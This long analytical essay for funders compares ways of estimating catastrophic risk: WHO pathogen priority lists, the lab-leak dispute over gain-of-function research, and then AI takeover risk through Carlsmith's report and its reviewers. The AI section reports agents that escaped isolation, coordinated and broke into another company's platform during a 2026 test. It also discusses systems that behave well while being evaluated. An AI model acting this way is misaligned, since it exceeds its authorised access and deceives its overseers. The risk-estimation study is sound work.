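The Ebola epidemic in West Africa from 2014 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people, and no licensed vaccine existed. WHO responded with the R&D Blueprint, a plan to have research under way before the next epidemic. In December 2015 experts chose the first priority diseases, including Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah virus and the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS.

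WHO made the selection more formal for its 2017 review. Si Mehand and colleagues describe the procedure in *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases in Need of Research and Development* (2018). Experts first used the Delphi method to shorten a long list of diseases. They then scored the remaining diseases on eight weighted criteria, such as how easily a disease spreads between people, how severe it is, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. Finally, they reviewed the scores and settled the list. They did not estimate how likely an epidemic of each disease was in a given year or how many people it would kill.

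These scoring systems usually add up the points, whereas the expected harm from a hazard is a product of factors such as spread and severity. Suppose each of those two factors is scored out of 10 and they count equally. A disease that scores 0 for spread and 10 for severity gets a total of 10, and one that scores 4 for both gets 8. The first disease ranks higher although it could never cause an epidemic. Experts can catch an error this obvious in the final round, but they may miss smaller distortions.

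WHO deliberately left some major dangers off the list, such as pandemic influenza, smallpox and HIV, because other programmes already supported research on them. This makes the list more useful to a funder looking for neglected diseases, but a disease's absence doesn't mean the experts thought it was harmless.

In February 2018 WHO added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases, as a placeholder for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill. The definition is broad enough to include an engineered pathogen. The entry gives funders a reason to support methods that scientists can adapt quickly to a new disease, such as a vaccine design in which only one component has to change. But WHO attached no probability or death toll to Disease X, so a funder can't use the list to decide how much to spend on it compared with Ebola.

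WHO went further in 2024 and asked more than 200 scientists to assess whole families of pathogens. They considered 28 families of viruses and a core group of bacteria, containing 1,652 pathogens in all, and rated how likely each family was to cause an international emergency. They also named "prototype" pathogens, which researchers can study in depth in the hope that the results will apply to related ones. If a new virus emerges from a family that researchers know well, they won't have to start from nothing. The same work could help against an engineered virus from that family, unless its makers had altered it enough to defeat the vaccines or drugs. Like Open Philanthropy's tiers, the ratings were still broad categories, so funders can't use them to work out how to divide the money.

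### Outbreaks since the lists

Later outbreaks provide a weak test of the WHO lists. In December 2015 the experts put Zika in the second tier of priorities, and less than two months later WHO declared an emergency over birth defects linked to it. WHO declared three new international emergencies between the 2018 list and the 2024 framework, over Ebola in 2019, Covid-19 in 2020 and mpox in 2022. Only Ebola was on the 2018 list, although the list also included SARS, which is caused by a close relative of the Covid-19 virus, and the experts had discussed mpox that year.

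This record is fairly good, but Ebola and SARS had caused earlier epidemics, so someone who listed the worst recent outbreaks might have done as well. Disease X can't count as a success because any new disease would have fitted it. None of these outbreaks shows how well either ranking assesses the risk from engineered pathogens. The DHS ranking is even harder to test because bioterrorist attacks have been very rare.

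Some research money did follow the WHO list. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations launched in 2017 to develop vaccines, chose three of the listed diseases, Lassa fever, MERS and Nipah, as its first targets. Oxford scientists with CEPI support were working on a MERS vaccine when Covid-19 appeared, and they used the same carrier virus for their Covid-19 vaccine. The list was at most partly responsible for this work, because MERS had worried researchers since 2012 and the Oxford scientists had other backers. Across the field, recent outbreaks seem to have attracted more money than a place on the list did. In the spending surveys of Policy Cures Research, which tracks funding for neglected diseases, Ebola received far more than Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, which WHO had listed since 2015.

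## Why do estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens differ so widely?

DHS and WHO wanted research to protect people from dangerous pathogens, but some of that research can itself cause an outbreak. If scientists alter a virus to learn what would make it more dangerous, the altered virus could escape. A funder has to weigh the harm such a project might cause against the harm it might prevent, but scientists' estimates of the chance that such research causes a pandemic have differed by a factor of about 40 million.

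The dispute began with H5N1 bird flu, which has killed around 60% of people with known infections but doesn't spread easily between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, announced that his laboratory had altered the virus to spread between mammals, using ferrets as a stand-in for people. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*. Supporters hoped such experiments would help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature, while critics feared an accident. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to a 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year.

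In October 2014, after safety lapses at its own laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. People often call this work gain-of-function research, although the term also covers many harmless experiments.

### Two calculations from the same accident reports

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and gave an example of the risk assessment they wanted. They started with accidents reported between 2004 and 2010 by American laboratories working with regulated pathogens and toxins. Four workers had caught infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The reports covered 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate was about 0.2% a year for each laboratory.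 The true rate for level 3 laboratories was probably higher, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other levels.

In simulations and simple models, an infected worker had a 5 to 60% chance of starting a global outbreak. Multiplying this by the 0.2% annual chance that a worker in a given laboratory is infected gives a chance of about 0.01 to 0.1% that the laboratory would cause a pandemic in a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would infect 24 to 38% of the world's population, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill 1 to 60% of those infected. After a correction in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (2015), their estimate was 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths if a pandemic occurred. Multiplied by the chance of a pandemic, this is 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths for each year of work in one laboratory.

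Even the measured part of this calculation is uncertain. At one US government institute, workers caught three infections in 634,500 hours, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. That is more than 150 times the rate per person in the national reports, partly because those reports count everyone with access to a laboratory, even those who rarely went in.

Fouchier answered in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, published in January 2015. He used the same national reports but adjusted them for his laboratory's precautions and for the viruses it studied. The table shows how each step lowers Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

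| Fouchier's step | Divides the estimate by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses | 4 | Counted: there were none, which he treated as fewer than one |
| Counting his 10 workers instead of the average 34 | 3.4 | Counted |
| Extra containment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumed |
| Vaccinating workers | 2.9 | Measured in the general population |
| Giving antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Measured outside laboratories |
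| Less virus shed by a vaccinated and treated worker | 100 | Assumed, with some published support |
| Quarantining exposed workers | 100 | Assumed |
| Weaker spread than a pandemic virus | 2 | Assumed, partly from animal results |
| All steps together | About 40 million | |

The first five steps reduce the rate of infections in Fouchier's laboratory to less than one in a million years. The other three reduce an infected worker's chance of passing on the virus from 5–60% to at most 0.003%. Fouchier concluded that an infection with onward spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible.

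A factor of 40 million is about 7.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The four assumed steps multiply to 200,000, or 5.3 of those orders, and the counted and measured steps account for the other 2.3. If Fouchier had left out the three largest assumptions (10, 100 and 100), his estimate of 33 billion years would have been 330,000 years.

### Do the precautions multiply?

Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* disputed nearly every step of Fouchier's estimate. They knew of no evidence that virus laboratories have fewer accidents than bacteria laboratories. Fouchier had also excluded the bacterial infections but still counted the years that people spent working on bacteria, which makes the infection rate look too low. By the rule of three, he should have used 3 infections as the upper bound instead of 1.

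Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that extra precautions should count for something, but called Fouchier's factor of 10 for them "arbitrary". They thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times as Fouchier assumed, and only if somebody noticed the infection and the drugs worked against the altered virus. Many workers in the accident reports had probably already had vaccines or prompt treatment, so Fouchier was partly counting the same protection twice.

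Fouchier's multiplication also assumes that the precautions fail independently. He multiplied the effects of antiviral drugs and quarantine to get a 500-fold reduction (5 × 100), but both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, neither would help in that case, and together they would reduce the risk less than tenfold. That proportion is plausible, since *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) cites a simulation in which there was a 5 to 15% chance that nobody would ever detect an escape.

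Accidents can also bypass a laboratory's precautions. In three incidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed in 2014, staff sent material out of high containment because they wrongly thought it was safe. Fouchier later pointed out that none of these incidents is known to have infected anyone, but they show how a virus could reach people who hadn't been vaccinated and didn't know they needed to be.

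Fouchier's stronger argument was that an average for all laboratories may not describe a particularly careful one. He added that a decade of similar influenza studies had produced no recorded infections, but this is weak evidence. By his account, only a little over a handful of laboratories did this work, so the decade might amount to 50 laboratory-years. By the rule of three, no infections in that time would show only that the annual infection rate per laboratory was probably below 6%, which is 30 times Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure.

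Lipsitch and Inglesby also applied Ord and colleagues' warning about flawed arguments to Fouchier's estimate. Suppose a funder thought there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance that his reasoning was badly wrong, and that the risk in that case would be 0.01% a year, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The funder would then put the overall risk at about one in 10 million a year, which is more than 3,000 times Fouchier's upper figure but still 1,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate.

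### From one laboratory to thirty

A funder who supports a whole field also has to consider how many laboratories will do the work, and for how long. If *p* is the chance of an escape from one laboratory in a year, the chance of at least one escape from *n* laboratories in *y* years is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿʸ*

*Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape* (Klotz, 2015) used this formula to compare three values of *p*. An escape here means that an infected worker carries the virus into the community.

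| Chance of escape per laboratory per year | One laboratory, 10 years | 30 laboratories, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (accident reports) | 2% | 45% |
| 0.02% (Klotz's guess for a very careful laboratory) | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.0001% (Fouchier) | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Klotz then accepted Fouchier's infection rate but not his estimate of onward spread. With a 10% chance that an escape would start a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did, 30 laboratories would be expected to cause 4,200 deaths in ten years (0.0003 × 0.1 × 140 million). That is 14 deaths a year for each laboratory, and Klotz argued that no board overseeing research on human subjects would approve a project with that expected toll.

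In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015), Fouchier objected that there were far fewer than 30 laboratories and that Klotz had given no reason for keeping the 10%. Replacing that 10% with Fouchier's own figure of at most 1 in 100,000 would reduce the 4,200 deaths to less than one. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what happens after an infection, where the evidence is weakest. Fouchier conceded that his factor of 10 needed further analysis, that some of the strains under study had no readily available vaccine, and that safety measures can't stop someone from deliberately taking a virus.

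Klotz and Sylvester's worst case was much higher, at a 27% chance that ten laboratories would cause a pandemic within ten years. It used an escape rate from an early DHS study of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, which isn't a good guide to influenza laboratories. DHS had put the chance of an escape causing an infection at about 70% over 50 years, then cut that estimate more than 600-fold, to 0.11%. The National Research Council attributed the low figure partly to "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates". Lipsitch and Inglesby criticised Fouchier on similar grounds.

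### The Gryphon assessment

Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for an assessment by people with no personal stake in the result. The NIH commissioned one from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, according to the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB, 2016). Gryphon spent eight months on it and produced 1,021 pages. Its analysts used fault trees to model accidents, then simulated whether an infection would escape local control and how many people a pandemic would kill.

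Hardly anyone had measured how often laboratory workers make mistakes. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016), a co-founder of the firm that did the analysis, explains that the analysts had to borrow error rates from other industries. They could not rigorously estimate absolute risk with these rates, so they concentrated on how much riskier an altered virus would be than the natural one.

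A comparison like this can be reliable even when the error rate is unknown. Suppose we know only that workers make a dangerous mistake somewhere between once a year and once a century, so the absolute risk is uncertain by a factor of 100. If an altered virus would do 20 times as much expected harm as the natural one after the same mistake, it is still 20 times as risky. In one of Casagrande's examples, a change makes an outbreak two to three times as likely to escape local control and a pandemic ten times as deadly, so the risk rises 20- to 30-fold.

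These ratios, like DHS's shares of total risk, can't show whether a project is worth funding. Casagrande thought they could help decide which experiments need more precautions, but not whether the benefits justify the risk. People didn't agree on how much risk was acceptable even for natural viruses, and he suspected much of the dispute came from that disagreement. A funder might reject work on an altered virus while paying for work on a more dangerous natural one.

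The report did include some absolute figures. Undark reports that Gryphon expected American influenza and coronavirus laboratories to have an accidental infection once every 3 to 8.5 years, each with about a 1 in 250 chance of leading to a pandemic. Together these imply roughly one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years. The 1 in 250 chance is well below Lipsitch and Inglesby's 5 to 60% and more than 100 times Fouchier's highest figure, though the three estimates don't all cover the same viruses.

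Klotz tried to estimate the risk from altered bird flu alone, relying largely on Gryphon's numbers. Klotz's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2016) puts the chance of a pandemic from ten laboratories in ten years at 1.8 in 100,000, or about 1 in 5.6 million for each laboratory-year. That is at least 500 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and about 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's. If such a pandemic killed 140 million people, the expected toll would still be about 25 deaths for each laboratory-year. Klotz examined only one chapter of Gryphon's analysis, because the deadline made it nearly impossible for anyone to follow all of it in detail.

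Critics often complained about the length of the Gryphon report. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist and risk analyst who advised on the process, called the Gryphon team conscientious but their report "essentially unauditable". Casagrande came to agree that it was too complex, and said people could find support in it for whatever they already believed.

Casagrande's team has since begun to collect some of the missing data by watching people make mistakes in clinics and simulators. Open Philanthropy funded this work, which is unusually easy to defend as research on catastrophic risk because the results could replace one of the largest guesses in the calculation and would be useful to both sides.

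### What scientific reviewers could judge

Gryphon assessed the benefits of the experiments without putting a number on them. Its analysts collected the published arguments for and against the work, contacted the people who had made them, and interviewed researchers. They then judged whether each kind of experiment offered something that safer methods couldn't. Casagrande lists some benefits as critical and others as achievable in other ways. These judgements can't be subtracted from an expected number of deaths, and they relied partly on people whose own work was under review.

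Comparing experiments with alternatives is still the right approach. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that a funder who rejects a risky experiment can spend the money on other influenza research, so only the risky experiment's extra benefit counts. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, add that the benefits must be unachievable by safer means. A panel of virologists can judge whether a safer method would answer the same question and whether the proposed method would work.

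Reviewers have more trouble assessing the claim that an experiment's results will prevent a pandemic. CDC scientists said they had used genetic markers from ferret experiments to decide which natural strains to worry about. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether this had improved any decisions, because nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain before the pandemic began.

Uncertainty about how dangerous the altered viruses would be to people affects the benefits of the experiments as well as the risks. Fouchier argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people, which would make an accident less dangerous but also make the experiments a worse guide to human pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a case in which only a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous to people. The risk would be a quarter of what it would be if all the strains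 were dangerous, but at least three in four warnings based on the experiments would be false. They thought these false warnings might cancel or even reverse the public health benefit. That is not true in general, because if only one natural strain in 100 were dangerous, a warning that was right one time in four would be very useful.

A higher chance of success also makes this kind of project riskier, because a successful experiment creates the dangerous virus. A merit score that rewards feasibility can therefore favour the riskier of two proposals.

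Fouchier noted that natural influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, so the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. But the funder needs to know whether the research prevents more harm than it causes. If natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly and Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates were right, a year of research would have to prevent between 1/330 and 1/33 of one year's natural risk to break even. If Fouchier's estimate were right, it would have to prevent only about a billionth. Virologists who agreed about the science could still disagree about whether to fund the research because they believed different estimates.

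### From a pause to a ban

The pause on new funding lasted until December 2017. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the US health department lifted it on the advisory board's recommendation, after creating a new review process for experiments that would enhance potential pandemic pathogens. Department officials had to consider a project's risk-benefit analysis before recommending whether to fund it, but they did so in private. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish the reviews before the work began. Daniel Rozell, who studies science policy, told Undark that the assessment might have been a "fig leaf" because the outcome was so close to the starting point.

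The criteria left a lot of room for judgement. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reproduces an earlier American list, under which reviewers considered whether the research question was important for public health, whether a safer method was feasible, and whether the risks were manageable. The list set no maximum probability of a pandemic, so someone who believed Fouchier's estimate could approve a project that someone who believed Lipsitch and Inglesby's would reject.

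In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend potentially dangerous gain-of-function work and write stricter rules. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, the government suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

The new rules followed in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that would make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread or resist treatment, if serious harm to society could result. Applicants whose work might fall under the ban must prepare a risk-benefit assessment with their institution. A single independent body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, then advises the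 funding agency, normally within 90 days. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. According to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026.

This approach largely avoids the dispute over accident rates, because reviewers don't need to estimate how often workers get infected. To decide whether the ban applies, they ask whether an experiment is meant to produce one of the seven results, or has "a substantial risk" of doing so, and whether serious harm could follow. Virologists can predict the result of an experiment better than the chance of a pandemic. The drawback is that the ban applies equally to careless laboratories and very careful ones.

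The policy's wording is also broad enough for reviewers to disagree about what it covers. Lipsitch, who had long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. The policy allows work on vaccines and other medical products, and most purely computational research, even when it involves designing new biological agents.

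The ban does not cover private funders, and the government says it would need new legislation to extend it to them. Institutions that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the policy only encourages other institutions to adopt similar oversight. A foundation that wants to support such an experiment may therefore have to decide for itself which risk estimate to believe.

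## What can funders infer about AI accidents from the available evidence?

The dispute over altered viruses began with a count of infected laboratory workers, but there is no similar count for a global AI accident, in which AI systems do enormous harm that nobody intended. A funder who wants a probability has to build it from arguments. The best-known attempt, which resembles an event tree, was written in April 2021 by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

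Carlsmith asked how likely AI systems were to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He split this outcome into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
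|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. They go on to disempower nearly everyone for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

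He would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that skip a step, and he warned readers not to rely on the number. Low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note announcing this gives only the new total, so a funder can't tell which steps had changed. That matters because a funder who expects powerful AI sooner would want quick projects, while one who has lost confidence that people can contain it might pay for work on containment.

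### Reviewing the hazard estimate

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report. These reviewers gave their own probabilities for the hazard, which grant reviewers usually don't estimate. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects 12 of their reviews, along with forecasts that 21 superforecasters made later. The table shows some of the answers.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Overall |
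|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
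| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who merged some of the steps, gave the highest estimate, at more than 77%, which is nearly four million times Thorstad's. Reviewers who disagree this much haven't measured the same thing, so a funder can't treat their average as a noisy measurement.

The choice of average also matters a great deal. The median of the 12 reviewers' estimates is about 3%, close to Carlsmith's 5%. The mean is about 17%, and three reviewers' estimates account for most of it. Removing Soares alone would cut the mean to about 11%. A funder who ranks projects by expected value would normally use the mean, but here it depends heavily on whom Open Philanthropy happened to invite.

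Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the spread around a central estimate of AI catastrophe matters at least as much as the estimate. The spread matters to funders partly because a wide one leaves more to learn. A study of the risk's size would probably change few decisions if everyone competent put it near 3%, but when serious people give both 0.4% and 65%, finding out who is right could change how a lot of money is spent.

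The separate steps are more useful than the totals because they show where people disagree. Kokotajlo and Thorstad gave almost the same answer for step 1. Most of the gap between them comes from steps 3 and 5, on how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could stop unsafe ones. The superforecasters gave the first three steps together a 42% chance, against Carlsmith's 21%, but gave the last three only 0.5%, against his 25%. Some of the gap on the last three steps is moral, since step 6 is about how bad it would be for humans to lose power. The rest is about whether people would regain control after things began to go wrong, and research on that question could narrow the disagreement.

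Two people can also reach the same total for opposite reasons. Wallace and the software engineer both gave 2%. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070, while the engineer thought someone almost certainly would but that few of the systems would ever do serious damage. If both became sure that such systems would be built by then, Wallace's total would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%.

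Some of the 2021 figures for step 1 now look too low. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, and a 10% chance of such systems by 2070 is hard to defend in late 2026. A funder who relies on these reviews should at least replace the figures in the first column before using those in the last.

### Does splitting a disaster into steps make it look less likely?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares objects to Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, as well as to his numbers. Soares argues that a person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6%, and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps. He calls this mistake the "multi-stage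 fallacy".

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier steps into account, but Soares thinks people don't adjust enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and that each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and treating the steps as independent gives 1.6% for all six. The right answer is about 27%, because all six happen 53% of the time in a careless world and almost never in a careful one.

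Someone who reasoned properly would raise the probabilities of the later steps. Once the first step has happened, the world is probably one in which people are careless, so the chance of the second step is 82%, and the chances of the later steps are close to 90%. Few people would assign such high probabilities to events decades away.

Soares says he made the same mistake. His figures for a three-step version of the argument (85%, 95% and 95%) multiplied to 77%, but when he quickly filled in all six steps he got 69%.

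He also pointed out that the choice of which outcome to split up can affect the estimate. Someone could argue that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. Moderate-sounding probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would then give a 22.5% chance of survival, which implies a 77.5% risk.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do depend on several things all happening, and that multiplying the probabilities is then correct. One example is a person being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, just after winning the lottery. He thought the AI argument needed at least about three separate claims: powerful AI arrives, it is hard to make safe, and people fail to cope. If a hidden cause such as general carelessness links the steps, he would make that cause a separate step. On the survival argument, he noted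 that humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, so the three conditions aren't all necessary.

He conceded that he had been thinking of raising his probability for step 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds in which humanity loses control might overlap more than he had assumed. His three-step version also gives about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%), but this is not an independent check, because he had tried to keep the versions consistent.

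There is a little evidence on how people's multiplied answers compare with their overall estimates. Garfinkel was surprised that his six answers multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have predicted a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he believed the probability was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, compared with a direct estimate of 1%, although multiplying medians can mislead for other reasons. In all three cases the product was lower, as Soares predicted. This doesn't prove that the direct estimates are better, because an intuitive overall guess could just as well be too high.

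The objection is probably sound, but it explains only a small part of the disagreement. Garfinkel's two figures differ by a factor of about five, while reviewers who used the same six steps differ by factors of thousands or more.

### From test scores to harm

In 2021 Carlsmith and his reviewers were guessing about systems that nobody had built. More recent work tries to base the estimates on tests of real models. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts at a workshop judged how a language model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, would affect a probability in a risk model of cyberattacks. An analyst can then use a new AI model's score to get a rough probability. The paper describes this as a preliminary demonstration and suggests repeating the exercise with more participants, longer discussion and other steps of an attack.

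*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the idea to a whole risk model. It pairs each quantity in the model with a test, and experts estimate the quantity at five levels of AI capability, each represented by a benchmark task. The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. It resembles the Delphi method, except that the experts discuss their first answers with each other before revising them. Each expert gives a best guess and a range for each quantity.

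A model with 30 quantities would need 150 estimates from each expert in each round, so the experts work separately over a longer period instead of in one meeting. The paper says that a direct link from capability to risk would be preferable, and compares its use of experts to practice in the nuclear power industry.

The procedure makes estimates easier to criticise and update. If two experts disagree about the risk from a new model, they can look for the quantity on which they differ. But tests measure only whether an AI model can complete a task, and the step from the task to real harm is still a matter of expert opinion. Checking that step would require predicting the rate of attacks at a given level of capability and then counting the attacks that followed. That may be possible for cybercrime, which is common, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

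Hacking scores measure what a model can do when someone asks it to, but in an accident the model does something that nobody wanted. A model with a high score could do more damage, but the score is weak evidence of how likely it is to try. Tests of behaviour may also mislead because, as Carlsmith's report explains, a capable system with goals of its own would have a reason to behave well while people were deciding whether to release it.

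The mapping also has an upper limit. Once a model can complete the hardest task in the set, every later model gets the same score, so the experts' highest estimate has to be applied to systems that may be far more capable.

### Incidents as data

In 2026 funders got more direct evidence. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform during a security test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*.

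These cases show that deployed or nearly deployed systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions and that the developers' precautions sometimes fail, so funders no longer have to rely on arguments for either claim.

It is much harder to get a rate from the 19 cases OpenAI published. Lipsitch and Inglesby could divide four infections by 2,044 laboratory-years, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents had carried out. If the 19 cases came from a million tasks, the rate would be about 1 in 53,000. If they came from a billion, it would be about 1 in 53 million. The numerator is also uncertain, because it includes only what the company noticed and chose to publish. Developers that look harder for such cases and disclose more of them will therefore appear more dangerous.

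The 700 agents in the July attack could count as 700 failures or as one, because they were clearly not independent. If each of the 1,200 agents had separately had a 1 in 100 chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. A risk model that multiplied the failure rates of separate agents would therefore have been badly wrong, just as a model of two laboratory safety systems would be if it ignored a power cut that could disable both. This may be the most useful lesson for funders from METR's investigation, since it corrects the structure of a model and doesn't depend on the missing denominator.

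How much the incidents should change an estimate of catastrophic risk depends on how much more likely they were if the risk is high than if it is low. Carlsmith gives a 40% probability to step 3, that safe systems are much harder to build. Suppose that incidents like these had a 90% chance of occurring by now if step 3 is true, and a 60% chance if it is false, because even a manageable technology has early problems. Bayes' rule then raises the 40% to 50% (0.36 ÷ 0.72), and his total from about 5.1% to 6.4%. If the incidents were equally likely either way, neither estimate should change.

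Accidents could also lower the probabilities of the later steps. Carlsmith gave step 4 a lower probability partly because he expected early failures, which he called warning shots, to make people more careful. Soares expected people to waste them. In his comments on the report, he described Covid-19 as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and bet that governments would not even stop gain-of-function research because of it. The US government's ban in July 2026 counts partly against that bet, though it covers only federal funding. Carlsmith cited the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did far less damage than Covid-19. The historical record doesn't clearly favour either view.

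A fall in the number of incidents would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that their models had become better at hiding it. Carlsmith expected more capable systems to produce fewer warning shots whether or not they were safer, because they would be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch.

Experience with AI accumulates much faster than experience with laboratory research. If a model completed three million tasks without a certain kind of failure, the rate of that failure would probably be below one in a million, by the rule of three. A widely used model could reach that number soon after release. The bound would apply only to that model and to failures that someone would notice. Developers replace their models within months, and a new model may fail in different ways, so much of the count has to start again.

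### Who should give up computing power for safety?

A funder who can't settle on a probability can still ask which decisions depend on it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan, is an example. An AI company divides its computing power among research that makes its models more capable, research that makes them safer, and serving customers. The paper examines whether, if a regulator wants more safety research, the computing power should come from serving customers or from capability research.

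In the reference case, half the computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The company takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. During that period the danger in any month is:

*hazard = (risk from time spent at this capability + risk from each advance × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)*

One part of the risk grows if progress is slow, because people are exposed to a dangerous system for longer. The other part depends on how far the technology advances, not how fast. Safety knowledge reduces both parts, and what researchers learn early reduces the risk from then on. If *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

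The 75% reference probability comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats it as the top of a range. Samotsvety, another forecasting group, estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and survey medians range from 5 to 10%, although these are not estimates for a period of full-speed progress.

Taking computing power from customers reduces the services they receive now. Taking it from capability research delays better models, and also delays the day when the company no longer needs that research and can give the freed computing power to customers. For example, halving the research share would delay completion from month 18 to month 22. The better source therefore depends on how much customers would gain at the end. In the baseline, the computing power should come from customers if they would receive more than 63.5% of the total afterwards,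 and from capability research otherwise.

Gan's regulator can reduce customers' services by up to 11.5% over the 18 months. Of the plans tested that draw entirely on customers' services, the best does most of the extra safety work early. The table shows the results of this plan for different starting probabilities.

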